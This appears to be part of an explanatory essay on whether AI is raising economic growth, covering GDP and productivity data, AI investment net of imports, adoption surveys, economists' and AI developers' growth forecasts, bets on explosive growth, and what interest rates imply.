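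But output per hour rose only about 2 percent in total between 2019 and the third quarter of 2024, so part of the surge may be a late recovery. In the latest year, a fifth of the gain came from people working fewer hours. Britain's statistics office also recently changed how it measures hours, which raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 1997 from 1.1 to 1.3 percent. News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026) notes that the office advises users to look at longer trends rather than single quarters.

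AI may have contributed to British growth in another way. Computer programming and consultancy grew by 4.4 percent in the third quarter and was the largest contributor to GDP growth in 2026. Many of the firms whose sales rose most work in AI and cloud computing, though the statistics office can't tell how much of those sales came from AI.

### What went into America's 4.3 percent

*Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), from the commentary site Freedom Bunker, breaks down the American figure into parts that add up to the official total.

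| Part of GDP | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 2.8 |
| Business investment and housing | 2.1 |
| Larger stocks of unsold goods | 1.6 |
| Government | 1.0 |
| Exports minus imports | −3.2 |

AI was behind much of the investment. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent, while housing investment fell. The spending comes from few companies. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that among listed companies, all the growth in capital and research spending in 2025 came from the largest ones that were positive about AI.

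However, much of this equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on foreign servers, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million and GDP rises by $40 million. The subtraction removes foreign production that the investment figure included, so it doesn't mean that imports reduce American output.

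In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, which would put the direct net effect near zero. But his calculation leaves out data centre construction, and some of the imported chips may still have been in warehouses. Statisticians count those chips as unsold goods, so the comparison could understate AI's contribution. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton identifies larger stocks of unsold goods as the big difference from the previous quarter.

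### How much growth comes from building AI?

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, offer the most careful public breakdown. All three are economists at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers. Each contribution is roughly:

share of last quarter's GDP × annual growth rate of that spending

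A category that makes up 1 percent of GDP and grows at 40 percent a year therefore contributes 0.4 percentage points. Soto and colleagues then subtract net imports of computers and parts. They subtract less to allow for imports that households buy, because those belong to consumer spending. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters.

| Percentage points of annual growth | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
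|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The result varies a lot from quarter to quarter because companies import equipment in bursts. The categories are also too broad, since they include ordinary office computers and power equipment for other industries. Spending totals from the technology companies are too broad as well. Only about a third of the property and equipment Amazon owned at the end of 2025 was servers and networking gear, according to Soto and colleagues.

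Other estimates seem to disagree widely. Gizmodo (2026) reports that the economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero". Most of the gap comes from imports, which Hatzius subtracts and Furman does not. Furman's share also looks large because the rest of the economy was barely growing. For example, a contribution of 0.7 percentage points is a third of 2.1 percent growth but only a sixth of 4.3 percent growth.

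Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, shows in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that the estimate depends heavily on the definition used. He attributes 50 percent of year-over-year growth in the second quarter of 2026 to technology investment on the broadest measure, and 36 percent on a narrower measure that subtracts imports. He settles on about a third, which is close to the Federal Reserve economists' result for early 2026.

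This doesn't mean that growth would have been a third lower without AI, because some other projects would have gone ahead instead. Data centres compete with those projects for builders, chips and loans. Other business investment fell year on year for six quarters in a row up to early 2026. Dean Baker, in The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, reports that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after falling for decades.

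On the other hand, AI has raised share prices, and richer shareholders spend more. Knightley estimates this extra spending at about $144 billion a year, or 0.44 percent of GDP. But he counts the whole rise in household financial wealth since ChatGPT's release, and some of that would have happened without AI.

Investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If AI investment makes up 2 percent of GDP and grows by 40 percent in a year, it adds 0.8 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. If companies spend the same amount the next year, it adds nothing, even though they are still building at a record pace. If they cut spending by a quarter, growth falls by about 0.7 points, because AI investment had reached about 2.8 percent of GDP. Building data centres can therefore keep growth high for a few years, but lasting growth has to come from how people use them.

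### Are the industries that use AI pulling ahead?

If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in industries whose work AI can do. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries into three groups by how exposed they are to AI. The most exposed are information, finance, and professional and business services. Manufacturing, health and retail are in the middle, and the least exposed include construction, transport and hospitality. They measured each group's productivity as inflation-adjusted output per hour worked.

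Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, but it also did so before generative AI. If those industries had grown one percentage point a year faster than construction and hospitality for a decade, another year with the same gap would not be evidence of an effect. A widening gap in growth rates would suggest one, but Soto and colleagues find that the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time.

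The comparison measures how much of an industry's work AI could affect, not how much each firm uses AI. It also can't rule out that AI helped the exposed industries while something else, such as high interest rates, held them back. But it is better evidence than the national average, and it does not yet show an acceleration due to AI.

This result is unsurprising because so little of the economy's work involves AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI played a part in about 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026. If AI cut the cost of that work by a quarter, and labour is 60 percent of costs, Hulten's theorem gives a total productivity gain of about 0.2 percent. Spread over the years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far too little to see in national statistics.

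### Other reasons for faster productivity

The business cycle can raise productivity, because when demand picks up, firms often get more work out of their existing staff before hiring. American output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the third quarter while hours worked rose by only 0.1 percent. AI could explain this, but so could restaurant staff serving more customers and drivers delivering more parcels per trip. Government spending, including on the war with Iran, also raised demand.

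**Revisions.** BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, which the agency has since raised to 2.2 percent. The third-quarter estimate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent within a month. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the revision to investment, mainly because of new price data. When statisticians decide that software prices rose less than they thought, the same spending counts as more software. The full third-quarter revision of 0.9 points was larger than AI investment's estimated net contribution to growth in early 2026.

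**Immigration and layoffs.** Average productivity can rise when low-paid workers leave. If 90 workers each produce 100 an hour and ten produce 50, the average is 95. If those ten leave, the average rises to 100, although nobody has become more productive and total output has fallen. Lower immigration or layoffs in less productive jobs could have this effect. The consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 112,713 announced American job cuts that employers attributed to AI, 24 percent of the total. But employers may blame AI because investors like to hear it, and total layoffs hardly changed in September. Slower hiring could matter more, since some firms told the Federal Reserve that AI had let them delay or reduce hiring.

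### How many firms use AI, and how much?

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would use it in a little under five years. Larger firms are generally more likely to use AI, so the share of workers at firms using it is higher than the share of firms using it.

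Surveys of people give higher figures. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, report that 37 percent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user, but the manager answering for the firm may not know about it. Neither kind of survey measures how many hours of work involve AI, which matters most for productivity. Soto and colleagues cite surveys showing that use is shallow even where many firms have adopted AI.

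The data on profits are similar. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37 percent. Competition could explain part of this, because if all firms cut costs, they may have to pass the savings on to customers. Their productivity would still rise. The flat figure is therefore better evidence that few firms have gained an advantage from AI than that AI has no economic value.

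### What GDP leaves out

Using a free chatbot to plan a holiday or understand a medical letter adds nothing to GDP, however useful the answer is. If the chatbot replaces a $300 session with a tax adviser, measured output may even fall, unless the customer spends the money on something else. Knightley cites bank data showing that only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month.

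Statisticians also struggle to measure services that improve or get cheaper. A law firm that uses AI to review contracts might halve its price and do the same number of reviews, which would halve its revenue. If the official price index doesn't reflect the price cut, the firm's measured output will halve too, even though its clients get the same service. Measured productivity can also be too low for several years when firms spend staff time reorganising around AI, which is the J-curve described earlier.

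These gaps are unlikely to hide a doubling of growth. GDP already left out the value of free search engines and online maps, so AI raises true growth above measured growth only if the missing value is growing faster than before. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so to hide one extra percentage point of growth, unmeasured benefits would have to increase by about $310 billion every year, or more than $2,000 per household. After five years, the average household would be getting over $10,000 a year in extra unmeasured value. That is hard to believe when so few households pay for better versions of the same tools.

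### Why the data fit such different futures

The forecasts that MIT Stone Center compares range from 0.07 to 2.10 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. Current data can't easily separate the lower ones. If TFP growth typically strays one point from its average in any year, the average over n years is uncertain by about 1/√n points. To tell two forecasts apart with reasonable confidence, the gap between them should be at least twice that uncertainty:

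years needed ≈ (2 / gap in percentage points)²

Acemoglu's forecast is 0.07 points a year and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.68, so telling them apart would take about 11 years. Telling Acemoglu's forecast apart from the extreme scenario's 2.10 points would take about one year. In practice both would take longer, because nobody knows exactly how fast TFP would have grown without AI.

So if AI had already been adding two percentage points a year for several years, the effect would almost certainly be visible. But the formula assumes a constant effect, whereas Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios hardly differ before 2028. An economy could look much like today's whether it was heading for 5 percent growth in 2030 or AI would never add more than a tenth of a percentage point. The muted figures are therefore evidence against a large effect now, but only weak evidence against one in the 2030s.

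The difference should appear first in the hours of work people do with AI, because firms have to use AI widely before it can raise national output. In the substantial scenario, AI's share of all work doubles about every 13 months. If better surveys found that this share had stayed near 1.4 percent until the end of 2027, AI use would already be far below the level in that scenario.

The gap in productivity growth between exposed and unexposed industries should come next. If AI added two points a year to productivity growth in industries that make up a third of the economy, national growth would rise by only about 0.7 points. By the same formula, detecting the national change would take about nine years, but detecting a two-point change in the gap would take about one year if the gap were no noisier than national growth. Recessions and booms affect both groups, so comparing them removes some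 of the noise, though individual industries also have ups and downs of their own.

Hours worked can then help explain any widening. If productivity in finance or law rises because output grows faster while hours hold steady, AI is a plausible cause. If output stays flat and hours fall, AI may be replacing workers, or firms may just be cutting back. American figures by industry come out every quarter, and Britain will publish its first industry breakdown under the new method in March 2027.

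## What do economists, forecasters and AI developers expect?

Most conventional forecasts put American economic growth at about 2 percent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute compared nine official and private forecasts of average growth from 2025 to 2029. Eight of them, including those of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The ninth, from the White House's budget office, is 2.8 percent. That office has an incentive to be optimistic, because forecasting faster growth makes deficits look smaller.

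The institute also asked people how fast the economy would grow if AI progressed slowly or quickly.

### Growth under three kinds of AI progress

Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and colleagues ran this survey from October 2025 to February 2026, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, which took an average of eight hours.

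Each scenario describes what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all the jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but firms need not have adopted it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

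The table shows each group's median forecast of American GDP growth, in percent a year. The last column gives their forecasts without assuming any scenario.

| Group and period | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–29 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| AI experts, 2025–29 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2025–29 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Public, 2025–29 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
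| Economists, 2045–49 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| AI experts, 2045–49 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Superforecasters, 2045–49 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Public, 2045–49 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Growth averaged 2.4 percent from 2021 to 2025, so doubling it would mean 4.8 percent. Only the AI experts expect that much, and only for the late 2040s, after rapid AI progress.

In the rapid scenario, economists' median forecast is that output per hour will grow by 4 percent a year in the late 2040s, about double the 1.9 percent growth in 2025. They expect GDP to grow more slowly than that because the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one falls from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. This lowers growth by about half a percentage point a year.

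The medians come with a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual ranges, which implied about a one in four chance that growth would average at least 4.7 percent in 2025–29 if AI progressed rapidly. Without that assumption, the chance was below one in ten. Growth in 2025 and 2026 has been close to 2 percent, so the remaining three years would now have to average more than 6 percent to reach 4.7 percent overall.

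### Same AI, different growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Tom Cunningham, 2025) compiles 14 published estimates of AI's effect on growth. Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and much less about the economics. The survey suggests the opposite, because the AI experts' growth forecasts differed widely even when they all assumed the same rapid scenario. The middle half of their forecasts for the late 2040s runs from 3.1 to 10 percent.

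Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, by source. For growth up to 2030, 79 percent of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and 16 percent comes from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario. Another 5 percent comes from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

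A second panel, surveyed in February 2026, supports this conclusion. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, double the main survey's figure, but also forecast 2.5 percent growth for 2025–29. The forecast for the late 2040s was half a point higher, at 3 percent.

However, the rapid scenario has no upper limit, so two people may forecast different growth because one pictures AI that only just surpasses people and the other pictures a far more capable system. The calculation would count this as disagreement about economics, even though they disagree about AI. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, but they acknowledge that their sample may not include people with the most extreme views, so Cunningham could still be right about those people.

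### Predictions from the AI business

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas quote several much higher predictions in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, published in September 2026. Dario Amodei gave a figure of 10 to 15 percent a year in the *New York Times* that February. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying growth could reach "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year".

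Elon Musk's prediction will be the easiest to check. According to The Tribune, he guessed in September 2026 that AI "roughly doubles US GDP growth next year", from 2 to 4 percent, and "maybe even more". Building AI infrastructure could help, but after subtracting imports it added only about 0.7 percentage points to growth in early 2026. Tripling that contribution would still leave growth slightly below 4 percent. Even if Musk is right, one year of doubled growth would not meet the five-year test.

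All three men benefit when investors expect a lot from AI. Amodei and Musk run companies that develop it, and Aschenbrenner runs a fund that invests in it. That doesn't make them wrong, and some of Amodei's predictions are bad publicity for his industry. In 2025 he suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was 6 percent, even assuming rapid AI progress. Musk has a record of predicting dates that are too early. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, which didn't happen.

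### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas agree with the AI companies that AI will become far more capable, and they accept that a standard growth model can produce explosive growth. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because it would require five assumptions to hold at once.

Moll and Imas expect "long and variable lags" before AI automates work throughout the economy. The economists in Karger's survey also expect slow adoption. Their median forecast is that, even with rapid AI progress, people will use generative AI in only 24 percent of working hours by 2030.

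Instead of continuing to spend heavily on what AI automates, people may spend their extra money on things that still require human work or scarce materials, such as personal care or a house in a popular city. Baumol's cost disease would then slow growth.

**Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.** This might not happen if most of the gains went to a few wealthy owners who spent little of them, while workers had less to spend.

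**Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the gain.** Better AI may help attackers as well as the firms they attack.

Moll and Imas also doubt that AI will automate research and make technology advance explosively. The slow pace of drug trials is one reason to agree with them.

If one of these assumptions failed, growth could still be well above 2 percent. Moll and Imas themselves call 4 to 5 percent "a much more reasonable baseline" for the next 10 to 15 years, which is at least double that rate. They say they are not making a forecast, so this is only weak evidence that growth will double. But it shows that someone can reject Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's predictions and still find a doubling plausible.

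They also recommend thinking about people's future wealth before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year would be ten times as large after 15 years and 100 times as large after 30.

Moll and Imas think AI insiders overestimate growth mainly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. A programmer whose work has become several times faster may expect the same in hospitals and on building sites. Economists, in turn, could be underestimating growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled the forecasts towards it.

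### The bet on 15 percent

Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the paper on a century of progress in ten years, put up $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each put up $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At these four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side profits on average if its chance of winning is above 20 percent.

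MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak excludes growth that only recovers lost output. If output per person fell 12 percent in a recession and then rose 16 percent, it would be only 2 percent above the old peak (0.88 × 1.16 ≈ 1.02). The population figure counts only people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

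MacAskill's side would be paid in a world where everyone has become much richer. If they would value money less in that world, the odds understate their confidence. MacAskill's own winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

The bet may have grown since then. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), citing the economist Arnold Kling, reports that Moll now stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. It also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has joined MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson has joined Moll's.

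Moll would win even if growth rose to 10 percent a year and stayed there, so the bet can't show whether growth will double. Neither can an older bet between Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, and Ted Sanders. According to economist Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett can win if world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043.

Caplan wants to make a similar bet against Barnett, even though he expects to lose an earlier bet on whether AI could get top grades in his economics exams. He underestimated what AI could do, but that doesn't mean he is wrong about growth. Economists have also been too optimistic, for instance when they expected the late-1990s productivity boom to continue.

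### Why the forecasts range so widely

The table compares several estimates from Cunningham's list with two others. EconoTimes reports the forecast by the economist Gad Levanon, and Harford reports the one by ARK Invest, which manages funds that invest in new technology.

| Forecaster | Growth per year | Period | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points extra | Ten years | Few tasks worth automating |
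| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 points extra | To 2035 | Slow adoption |
| IMF, for Europe | 0.2 points extra | Five years | Few tasks worth automating |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points extra | Ten years after wide adoption | Broad adoption |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 points extra | Ten years | More productive office work, faster innovation |
| Levanon | 3 to 4 percent in total | To 2031, without a recession | Investment |
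| ARK Invest | 7 percent in total | Not given | New technology |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 percent in total | Within 20 years | Full automation |
| Epoch AI's model | 30 percent in total | By 2035 | Automation and huge investment |

The highest growth estimates assume that AI can do nearly all work. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth reaches 18 percent if AI can do every task within 20 years, and output doubles every four years if that takes only five years. In their business-as-usual scenario, some tasks always remain too complex for AI, and growth does not jump in this way.

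**Adoption.** Three of the lowest estimates, from Acemoglu, the IMF and Penn Wharton, assume that AI will be worth using in 23 percent of the tasks it could affect. That figure comes from the computer vision study described earlier. If it is too low for language models, all three estimates are too low. Because they share this assumption, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

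Some higher estimates are also based partly on others. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimated that AI could make GDP almost 30 percent larger after ten years, assuming it adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They based that assumption partly on Goldman's estimate. A more recent BIS bulletin, *AI and the global economy*, called AI's effect on productivity potentially large but "uncertain and uneven".

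In Epoch AI's model, a planner invests whatever amount is best in the long run. By that standard, the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is roughly four fifths of American GDP and far more than it did invest. Ege Erdil, the lead author, said he didn't personally predict 30 percent growth over the next ten years, so the model's result is not his forecast.

These forecasts cover different periods. Goldman's estimate covers the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI, so 2 percent growth in 2027 would not prove it wrong. Penn Wharton expects AI's contribution to peak in 2032, at 0.2 percentage points. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Someone could therefore accept Goldman's estimate, take Moll's side of the bet and still expect explosive growth later this century.

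### What do interest rates imply?

Long-term interest rates offer another way to find out what people expect. Those who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push rates up today. Economists often summarise this as:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

Here θ (theta) measures how much people want to spread their spending evenly over time, and is typically between 1 and 2. If everyone became certain that growth would rise permanently from 2 to 4 percent, real interest rates would rise by 2 to 4 percentage points. If the faster growth started in ten years, the rate on a 30-year bond would rise by about 1.3 to 2.7 points, because growth would be faster in only 20 of its 30 years.

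In 2025 the US government could borrow for 30 years at about 2.5 percent above inflation, compared with about 4 percent in 1999. Investors clearly weren't confident that growth would double and stay high. Rates have risen since, but not necessarily because investors expect AI to speed up growth. The Tribune reports that the brokerage Dolat Capital attributes the rise in bond yields to heavy government borrowing, policy changes in Japan, and spending on infrastructure and defence. AI companies also borrow to build data centres, which can raise rates even if investors expect the data centres to do little for growth.

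Low interest rates are weak evidence against explosive growth if investors think it is possible but unlikely. Suppose they give it a one in five chance, as the bet's odds imply, and consider a bond that pays $100 in 30 years. In four cases out of five the bond is worth as much as usual, so its price should fall by at most 20 percent. This raises its yearly yield by no more than about 0.74 percentage points (−ln 0.8 / 30 ≈ 0.0074), which could easily be too little to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing.

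The formula also assumes that people expect to share in the growth. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers interest rates. If nearly all the gains went to people who already own a lot of capital, most households would have no reason to save less. An extinction risk from AI would raise rates, because people who doubt they will live to spend their savings have less reason to save. A large rise in rates could therefore mean that investors expect a boom or fear a catastrophe.

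Investors could also be wrong. A fund manager who expects AI to raise interest rates can bet against long-term bonds, but might lose money for years before being proved right. Few clients would wait that long, so prices may reflect AI's long-run effects poorly even if some investors understand them.
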